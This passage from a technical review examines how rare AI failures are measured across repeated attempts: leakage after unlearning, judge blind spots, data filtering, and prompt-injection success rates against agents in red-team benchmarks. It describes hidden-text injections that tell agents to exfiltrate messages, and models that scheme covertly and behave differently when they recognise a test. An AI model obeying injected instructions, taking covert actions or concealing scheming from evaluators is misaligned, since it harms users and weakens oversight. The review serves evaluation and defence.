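| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The control model was not trained on anything about the 20 authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Some questions, such as which genre an author writes in, have only a few plausible answers, so a model that keeps guessing will soon name the right one. The judge, which checks whether a response implies the correct answer, presumably also marks some wrong responses as correct.

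At 128 attempts, NPO's 74.5% was 12 percentage points above the control, while the original model was 26 points above it, so NPO had removed about half of the leakage that guessing can't explain. At one attempt, it had removed about two thirds. The unlearning does look less complete as attempts increase, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

An example from MUSE shows the same problem with a single question, which asks for the new number of a Polish bus route to the town of Hel, formerly route 666. The answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, all three unlearned models in the example gave irrelevant text. When each model gave 64 random responses, all three produced 669 at least once, but so did the retrained control. A model that has never read the article can still guess that the new number is close to the old one. If it guesses 669 once in 50 attempts, it has about a 73% chance of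 doing so at least once in 64. Producing 669 is therefore evidence that the unlearned models remembered the article only if they do so more often than the control.

In other MUSE examples, the control also gave the correct number of job cuts at Vodafone (11,000) and amount of stolen data (100 gigabytes) in the worst of 128 responses. An exact figure like 11,000 is much harder to guess, and the model may have learned it from another article still in its training data. If so, the control is still the right comparison, because unlearning one article can't be expected to remove facts that appear in others.

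Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) had already tested unlearned models by drawing many responses to each question. According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, that earlier study averaged leakage over individual responses, which can hide how it adds up over repeated attempts. NPO's average leakage on TOFU was 19.0% under greedy decoding and 20.5% with random sampling. The average barely changed because two shifts nearly canceled out. With random sampling, questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked on 10.7% of attempts, while questions that had leaked every time did so on only 62.4%. Scholten and colleagues also proposed adding a term to NPO that makes the model's responses less varied. In the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, this version leaked slightly more than plain NPO, at 76.4% after 128 attempts.

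### When a model leaks less than the control

Several methods leaked less than the retrained control, but that may not make them better than complete removal. LoUK's leakage was less than a third of the control's at one attempt, but the two were almost level by 128 attempts. Between 64 and 128 attempts, LoUK's leakage rose by 12 points and the control's by 6. If those trends continued, LoUK's leakage would exceed the control's before 256 attempts. We would expect this pattern if LoUK had made the answers rare without removing them.

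A model trained with RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, leaked far less. RULE starts with a model that has already gone through unlearning and draws 20 responses to each question about the forgotten authors. It adds the responses that contain the right answer to the set of texts to unlearn, then continues training on the larger set. After three rounds, the model leaked the answers to only about 16 of the 400 questions in 128 attempts. Its scores on the remaining authors were slightly higher than the original model's.

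By the baseline standard, however, a rate of 4% is suspicious, because a model that was not trained on information about the authors reaches 62%. A model that avoids the right answer this reliably must either retain some information about which answer is right or have stopped giving plausible answers to these questions at all. If it retains the information, someone might work out the answer to a question with few options by noticing which one the model never gives.

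On WMDP, NPO produced the second result. The model's accuracy was 26% regardless of the number of attempts. A single guess would score about the same, but a model that guessed afresh each time would have approached 100%, as in the four-option example in the first section. When given a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. Asked to answer in its own words, it often wrote gibberish. Unlearning had made the model useless on this subject. That would stop an attacker who can only send requests, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone from the weights.

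RULE was much less successful on MUSE, which scores a response by how many of the answer's words appear in it. The average best score rose from 0.15 with one attempt to 0.68 with 128, while the original model's rose from 0.38 to 0.97. The comparison includes no control, so it is unclear how much of the 0.68 comes from guessing. RULE also lowered the model's score from 0.32 to 0.20 on the articles it was supposed to remember.

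The choice of training questions may explain much of the difference. On TOFU, RULE was trained on the same 400 questions that the test used. On MUSE, the researchers wrote new training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. The two experiments also used different models and scores, so the training questions may not be the only cause. But the results suggest that RULE suppresses facts less reliably when the question is new than when it appeared in training. A reworded request from an attacker is closer to a new question, so RULE may be less effective against it.

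### Searching for rare bad outputs

RULE can only train against leaks that appear in its samples. Three rounds of 20 responses have about a 6% chance of including a leak that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. RePULSe, the method whose toy test the theory section described, tries to overcome this limit for bad behavior in general. Zhao and colleagues train a second model whose job is to write the responses that the main model should avoid. In the earlier notation, if the main model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and its reward is $r(y)$, the second model aims for the distribution

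$$\sigma(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{-b\, r(y)}$$

where $b$ is a positive number. This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. Suppose a bad response has a probability of one in a million and a reward 10 points below that of the ordinary responses. With $b$ at 1, its probability under $\sigma$ is about 2%, so it will turn up in a sample of ordinary size.

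Each training step combines two updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward of the main model's own responses, and a second update directly lowers the probability of the bad responses generated by the second model. The second model has to keep learning because the main model's remaining weaknesses change during training. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing the bad responses from the main model itself, but this had the original problem that the model produces fewer of them as it improves.

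After the toy test, Zhao and colleagues tried RePULSe on two larger models, SmolLM-135M with responses of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B with up to 100. They trained on 20,000 requests, a mix of ordinary ones and ones designed to provoke bad responses, and counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between the frequency of bad responses and the average reward minus the KL penalty. For the smaller model, this advantage appeared only where bad responses were already rare. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack, but that test used only ten requests.

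These models are very small, and the tests were too small to measure extremely rare outputs. Each version of Llama-3.2-1B produced about 50,000 responses, enough to measure a rate of one in 10,000 but not one in a million. The method also needs about twice as much computation per update. With weaker KL penalties, which leave the model further from the end of its training, ordinary reinforcement learning did better because it could make twice as many updates for the same number of samples. Zhao and colleagues expect bad responses to be harder to find when the starting model is already well trained, because it produces few for the second model to learn from.

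A more basic limitation is that RePULSe uses the same reward model to search for bad responses and to count them. If the reward model gives a harmful response a high score, the search won't target it and the test won't count it.

### Harm that the judge misses

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. In the main version, the reward for a response to a harmful request was 1 minus that probability. The paper studied what happens during training to confident misses, which are harmful responses that Jev rated safe with at least 93% confidence.

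Jev had this weakness before training began. Among responses labeled by people, it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open classifiers missed 15 and 16 of those 30. Lee and colleagues would have expected the first classifier to miss about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. Adding another judge of the same kind therefore helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

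The researchers tracked the confident misses during training with a separate judge, Qwen3Guard, which had no influence on the reward. In the main run on Llama, these misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful requests. They fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though in four of them the drop could have been due to chance. Their share of the remaining harm rose in most runs, because training removed harm faster when Jev detected it than when Jev missed it.

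In the main run, harmful responses that the judge scored as safe fell by almost two thirds, although the calculation in the theory section implied that they wouldn't become rarer relative to safe responses. They probably fell because learning to avoid harm that the judge detected also made the model less likely to produce similar harm that the judge missed.

This depended on the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a yes-or-no verdict, missed harm rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in another. Yet these models looked safer on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, where attack success fell from 28.7% to between 16% and 17%. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would not have noticed the increase. The model learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward. This happened in 92% of the groups of eight responses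 to a harmful request under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the graded reward.

Qwen3Guard also makes mistakes. Two people read 200 responses from the end of two runs, including a group that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The readers often disagreed with each other, and their final labels counted only 13.3% of that group as harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the automatic figures overstate the rate of confident misses, meaning harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, by a factor of seven to nine. If the same correction applies to the main run, about one response in 1,500 was a confident miss by the end. The readers saw no responses from the start of training, so they couldn't confirm that confident misses had become rarer. Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught at most one of the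 ten passed responses that the readers' final labels counted as harmful.

### Making the remaining failures less severe

Another approach accepts that some failures will remain and tries to make them less harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Earlier training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead gives each response a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

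$$r = h \times s$$

A seriously unsafe response has an $s$ of zero, so it earns no reward, however helpful it is. A response with a minor violation loses only part of the reward. The model can also earn a high reward by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so training pushes it less toward either full instructions or a flat refusal.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Thinking and the older o3 on 620 requests related to biological risks. Among the responses that broke OpenAI's rules, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so not all of the difference can be attributed to GPT-5 Thinking's safe-completion training. In a controlled comparison of two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, the one with safe-completion training also had less severe failures, but it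 broke the rules slightly more often on openly malicious requests.

The drop in severity gives only fairly modest protection against someone who makes repeated attempts. Suppose both production models break the rules once in 100 attempts. An attacker would need about 230 attempts on average to get a response of moderate or high harm from o3, and about 680 from GPT-5 Thinking. Because an attacker can discard the mild failures, the average severity matters less than the probability of a severe one. Average severity matters more to an ordinary user, who gets a single response and may act on it.

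### Training against covert actions

Experiments on deception have the further difficulty that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training.

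| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | not stated | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The roughly 30-fold reduction is large, but a rate of 0.4% still means about four covert actions in 1,000 similar situations. OpenAI reports that some of the remaining failures were serious. The reduction was much smaller in the realistic conversations, although the two results are hard to compare because the methods differed.

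After the training, the models more often recognized that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. Part of the measured drop may therefore come from better recognition of tests, in which case the rate in real use would be higher than 0.4%. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming and one that has learned to hide it can look the same. More attempts in the same environments would measure behavior under test more precisely, but wouldn't show which of these has happened.

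### Leaving the material out of pretraining

If training can't reliably remove dangerous knowledge, developers can try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered model is close to a baseline model that was never trained on this knowledge, except for whatever the filter missed.

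On fill-in-the-blank questions about the excluded subject, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers preferred these questions to ordinary multiple choice because a model can do well on multiple choice without knowing any biology. In the original version of their test, always picking the longest of the four answers gives 46% accuracy, well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

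The difference between absence and suppression was clearest when the researchers trained the models further. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. Before further training, the two methods worked about equally well. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained none of the dangerous material, quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, far more than the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. In the plot-twist experiment described earlier, by contrast, a model relearned a suppressed behavior faster than another model learned it for the first time.

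Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For a model trained on data with whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and their free responses were often false or repetitive.

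Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal signals for the unwanted subject. Before further training, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical training as the RMU model to catch up with an ordinary model. Measuring performance only before this training would therefore have ranked the methods in the wrong order for resistance to relearning.

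Even the 7,000-fold figure describes a model that still has some medical knowledge, though very little. Filters miss some relevant material and remove some that is irrelevant. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites an earlier filter that caught 98% of the relevant material, but more than half of what it removed was irrelevant. Its own method trains a model to store dangerous knowledge in designated weights that developers can then delete. Those weights can also capture some of the knowledge in documents that the filter mislabeled as harmless. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text to suppress the knowledge repeatedly during pretraining, to make it harder to teach the model later.

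People who can only send requests to a filtered model face a different obstacle, because repeated attempts can produce only guesses. Guessing works much better for single facts than for long procedures. If a procedure needs 20 independent choices and the model has a one in four chance of getting each right, about one in a trillion attempts will be entirely correct. The attacker would also have to recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones.

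This protection disappears if the attacker supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer in the request, the filtered models performed well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied a passage. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself if the information is public.

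Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behavior. A developer can drop documents about a particular virus, but a model can learn to deceive or to follow harmful instructions from much more ordinary text. Some earlier studies found that removing toxic text from pretraining made it harder to teach models to respond properly to toxic requests. In Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, by contrast, the token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model after the same refusal training, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. They suggest that a model can easily tell a subject it has never seen from one it has, whereas toxic language uses familiar words in a different way.

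## Results by number of attempts in released AI systems

The experiments so far mostly tested small open models without the filters that companies build around their products. For leading commercial systems, most published results by number of attempts concern prompt injection, a different kind of failure.

### Prompt injection

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent will read. Anthropic's safety and capability report *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the agent to send out recent internal messages. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the hidden text and may obey it as if the user had written it. Agents are vulnerable to this because the user's request and the outside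 material reach the model as a single text.

Removal is harder to define for hidden instructions than for harmful requests. An agent has to be able to follow instructions, so training can't remove that ability and can only teach the agent to ignore instructions from the wrong source. The closest equivalent to a never-trained baseline is how often the agent would take the same harmful action if the material contained no hidden instruction. For an action like emailing private files to a stranger, that rate is presumably close to zero.

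Developers have practical reasons to publish attempt curves for prompt injection. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost, so the threat inherently involves many attempts. A program can usually check whether the agent sent the message or ran the command, which avoids many of the problems with judges. Public competitions also supply thousands of attacks to test with.

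Developers more often report refusal results as averages. Anthropic gave Opus 5 each of 61 malicious coding requests ten times and reported that it refused 89% of the time. If every request had the same 11% chance of compliance on each attempt, that average would mean about 69% of the requests succeed at least once in ten attempts. The same average would mean only 11% succeed if the model always complied with the same few requests and never with the others.

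*OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an October 2026 news article by 鲍奕龙 (Bao Yilong), reports that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tested. For prompt injection through outside material, the article gives one score per model, 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. If Sol's score means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts could be from about 3% to 35%.

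### A government test and a public competition

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early result on repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes attacks on agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The attackers had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% of the time with 25 attempts at each attack.

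That increase is much smaller than it would be if all the attacks had been equally likely to work. If every attempt had a 57% chance, over 98% of the attacks would have succeeded within five attempts, so some of them must have failed almost every time. CAISI also points out that the average doesn't show differences in severity, since attempts to steal files succeeded less often than attempts at other goals but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

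Better attacks raised the success rate more than repeated attempts did. In one of the test environments, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to design it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in partnership with CAISI, CAISI's UK counterpart and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and the attempts' success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

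These rates depend heavily on the rules. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information. But most scenarios also required the agent's final reply to show no sign of the attack, so an attack would have counted as a failure if the agent sent the private files and then told the user. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging and submitted only about a quarter, so any success they overlooked would have counted as a failure too.

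For each model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. An ASR@N curve counts each scenario only once, but here participants could add to the total by moving on to an easier scenario or reusing an attack that had worked elsewhere. Successes could therefore accumulate steadily even if no attack ever worked in some scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues also tried the successful attacks on other models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. An attacker who makes many attempts against a weak model will often succeed, but will therefore learn less about how to attack a strong one.

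### Anthropic's curves

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Even this model, which had the lowest rate in the public competition, failed in most scenarios when the attacker had 100 attempts.

For the next model, Opus 4.6, attack success depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, citing the model's February 2026 system card, reported that an attack in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If the earlier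 test also had 14 scenarios, each one accounted for about seven percentage points.

Anthropic reported results for Opus 5, released in July 2026, on a new Gray Swan benchmark of 28 scenarios. The success rate was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. For the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the rates after 15 attempts were 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna), and a single attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

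Differences in filters probably don't explain this gap. Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards in this test, while the other companies' models ran as the public gets them, possibly with filters that would have improved their results. The choice of attacks may matter more. Gray Swan picked 1,130 attacks that had worked on many models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable because participants had developed attacks against that model directly. After the earlier competition, Gray Swan also gave developers the attacks on their own models to help them improve those models. A model trained on such attacks might resist similar ones better than new ones.

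Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 on an expanded version of the benchmark. The attack success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Among the other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from scenarios in which it controlled a graphical interface. The rate in those scenarios was 4.1% after 15 attempts. These results predate two models from November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

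### Comparison with independent attempts

If every scenario were equally hard, these curves would follow the formula for independent attempts. For a given average chance per attempt, this is the fastest they could grow, because unequal chances across scenarios always flatten the curve.

If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, Opus 4.5 would have failed in 38% of scenarios after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

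The three figures for Opus 4.5 look more like the result of two separate groups of scenarios than of a smooth range of difficulty. If attacks never worked in 37% of the scenarios and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the rest, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. If the chance per attempt instead followed a Beta distribution across scenarios, fitted to the first and last figures, the rate after ten attempts would be only about 27.5%. Still, three figures are very little evidence, and 100 attempts are too few to show that attacks never work in a scenario.

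The next table makes the same comparison for several newer models. The last column shows what the success rate after 15 attempts would be if all scenarios were equally hard.

| Model | Benchmark version | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
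| Fable 5 | Expanded | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9% |
| Opus 5 | Expanded | 0.4% | 4.8% | 6% |
| Fable 5.1 | Expanded | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |

The shortfall is large for GPT-5.6 Sol and disappears for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 may still be more resistant in some scenarios than in others, because its result comes from only five successes in about 7,100 runs (0.07%, which Anthropic rounds to 0.1%). When successes are this rare, 15 attempts are too few for the curve to flatten much, so a straight line over that range is weak evidence of what would happen after 1,000.

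Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker show the differences between scenarios more directly, because Anthropic counts both successful attempts and scenarios with at least one success. The attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns from earlier attempts, except in the browser test, which used attacks by professional testers. The table gives the July results for Opus 5 with reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

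| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected to fail at equal difficulty | Scenarios that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 2,600 attempts, so the overall average of 0.54% doesn't match the success rate in any scenario.

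### Why the same model gets different scores

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0% in its own system card and 4.8% in the one for Fable 5.1, although the model had not changed. Between the two system cards, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks to the benchmark. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave its cybersecurity and biology classifiers on. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. This substitution made little difference to the two Fable models' results on the benchmark, so the new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the increase for Opus 5.

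The published attack success rate for Fable 5.1 in the coding test is 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in its place. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered, so the published figure mostly measures Opus 4.8. The zero doesn't cleanly measure Fable 5.1 either, because the classifier had diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. Even if those requests were no harder to resist than the rest, 369 failed attacks can only rule out a success rate above about 0.8%.

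Opus 5's rate in the coding test also rose from 0.56% to 2.68% between the two system cards, with the same 40 scenarios. In the second test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Someone who compared the two cards without knowing this might think Opus 5 had become less safe.

Another discrepancy arose because, as Gray Swan found, some earlier tests labeled "without thinking" had let the models reason before they acted. Opus 5's success rate without thinking in the computer-use test was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% after the correction. Other changes to the test may have contributed to this increase, but the rate with thinking, which the mistake did not affect, fell slightly over the same period.

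Filters designed for prompt injection can lower the figures much further. Anthropic's strongest combination of filters, called auto mode, checks both incoming material and the agent's proposed actions. In the July browser test, it cut the number of scenarios with successful attacks on Opus 5 from 11 to zero. This result is for the model and filters together. Without the filters, the model still followed hidden instructions in 3.7% of attempts.

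### A stronger attacker

A new version of Shade provides the clearest evidence that a low curve does not mean the behavior has been removed. Gray Swan trained it for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each. Both tests in the next table used the same classifiers, with reasoning switched on and without the filters designed for prompt injection.

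| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 had no failures in 33 scenarios when the earlier attacker made 200 attempts in each. The stronger attacker succeeded in at least 29 of those 33. So most of the scenarios that had looked safe were safe only against one method of attack, and even many more attempts with the earlier attacker might not have revealed this.

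Opus 5's rate includes answers from Opus 4.8, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic considers the test more demanding than real conditions because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup, and repeated failures might reveal the attack. These are good reasons to expect a success rate below 91% in practice. They don't affect the conclusion about removal, because a model that had lost the tendency to follow hidden instructions would also resist a well-prepared attacker.

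Adding the filters for prompt injection reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18% per attempt, but at least one attack still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. A fivefold reduction from such a high rate makes almost no difference when an attacker has 200 attempts, though it would matter far more if the attacker had only one.

The Fable 5.1 results are harder to interpret because the classifier again decided which requests reached the model. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. At face value, this puts its failure rate below about one in 1,000 against an attacker that beat Opus 5 most of the time, which is compatible with training that removed the behavior in these scenarios, or nearly so. But nobody can tell from these figures how Fable 5.1 would have handled the 64% of requests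 that didn't reach it.

New attacks have also succeeded against newer models that earlier tests had failed to break. PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI security threats, says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and attacks based on ones the company has found in the real world. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result fits the pattern in Gray Swan's tests, where changing the attack mattered more than repeating the old one many times.

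## Statistical methods for behaviors too rare to observe directly

When a test finds no failures, researchers can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. They can estimate a rate too low to count only indirectly, by sampling from a version of the model that misbehaves more often or by extrapolating from cases where failures are easier to measure.

### Estimating success over several attempts

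Suppose a tester draws $n$ responses to a request, finds that $c$ of them are harmful, and wants to know the chance of at least one harmful response in $k$ attempts. Putting $c/n$ into the formula for independent attempts gives an answer that is too low on average. A better method is to ask what would have happened if the tester had drawn only $k$ of the $n$ responses. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ responses from $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them include no harmful response, so the estimate is

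$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With two harmful responses out of ten, for example, there are 120 ways to choose three responses, and 56 of them include no harmful one. The estimated chance of success in three attempts is therefore 64/120, or 53%, compared with 49% from the simpler calculation. The new estimator is unbiased (it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the test) because any $k$ of the $n$ independent responses are a fair sample of $k$ attempts.

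The estimator works only when $k$ is no larger than $n$. Predicting results for more than $n$ attempts requires an assumption about how success rates vary between requests, as in SABER. If none of the sampled responses is harmful, the estimator gives zero for every $k$, even if only ten were sampled.

### What a clean test rules out

The usual 95% upper bound on a failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes the chance of no failures in $n$ independent responses, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean test even less likely. Taking logarithms gives $n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05$. The right side is about −3, and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so

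$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean responses, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 26% chance of at least one failure, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A tester would need about 30,000 clean responses to lower the upper bound on the risk over 100 attempts to 1%. In general, a 1% bound requires about 300 times as many clean responses as the attacker has attempts.

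*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a test in which a version of o4-mini trained against scheming showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be about one in 930.

A model can fail at a task in more than a hundred attempts and still succeed later. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a model 128 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and it failed every attempt on 25 of them. When they ran the same model again with no further training, it solved seven of those 25 once each. By the formula above, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

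The number of different requests matters as well as the number of responses. Xu and colleagues also checked whether training a model on its own correct solutions had made it refuse fewer harmful requests. With ten requests, the refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 percentage points, a change that a single request could cause. With 50 requests, the decline disappeared. In three runs of the larger test on the same saved models, the measured changes were −5, −1 and −0.5 points.

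Even a test with 50 requests could produce a false alarm. For a second model, trained on answers chosen by majority vote, the three runs gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The −11.5-point change was statistically significant, so a researcher who ran the test only once might have published it as a loss of safety. Each run drew four responses per request, but responses to the same request tend to be alike, so the 200 responses were only as informative as about 70 to 110 independent ones. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. They recommend adding requests, since drawing more responses to the same ones would help less.

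### Importance sampling

Counting failures that occur once in a million attempts takes millions of responses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) did early work on ways to avoid this. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most probable next token, using models with only one to four layers. This is much simpler than estimating how often a whole response is harmful. They tested importance sampling, a standard statistical method, and extrapolation from the model's internal signals. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

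Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to complete responses. They sample from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the difference between the two models:

1. Draw $k$ responses from the modified copy.
2. Have a judge label each response, with $h = 1$ for harmful and $h = 0$ for harmless.
3. Give each harmful response a weight equal to its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the copy.
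4. Add up the weights and divide by $k$.

If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the tested model and $q(y)$ its probability under the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Each harmful response $y$ is sampled with probability $q(y)$ and weighted by $\pi(y)/q(y)$, so on average it contributes $\pi(y)$. Adding these contributions over all harmful responses gives the probability that the tested model responds harmfully.

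Suppose a model can give two harmful responses to a request, A and B, and the tester draws 100 responses from the copy.

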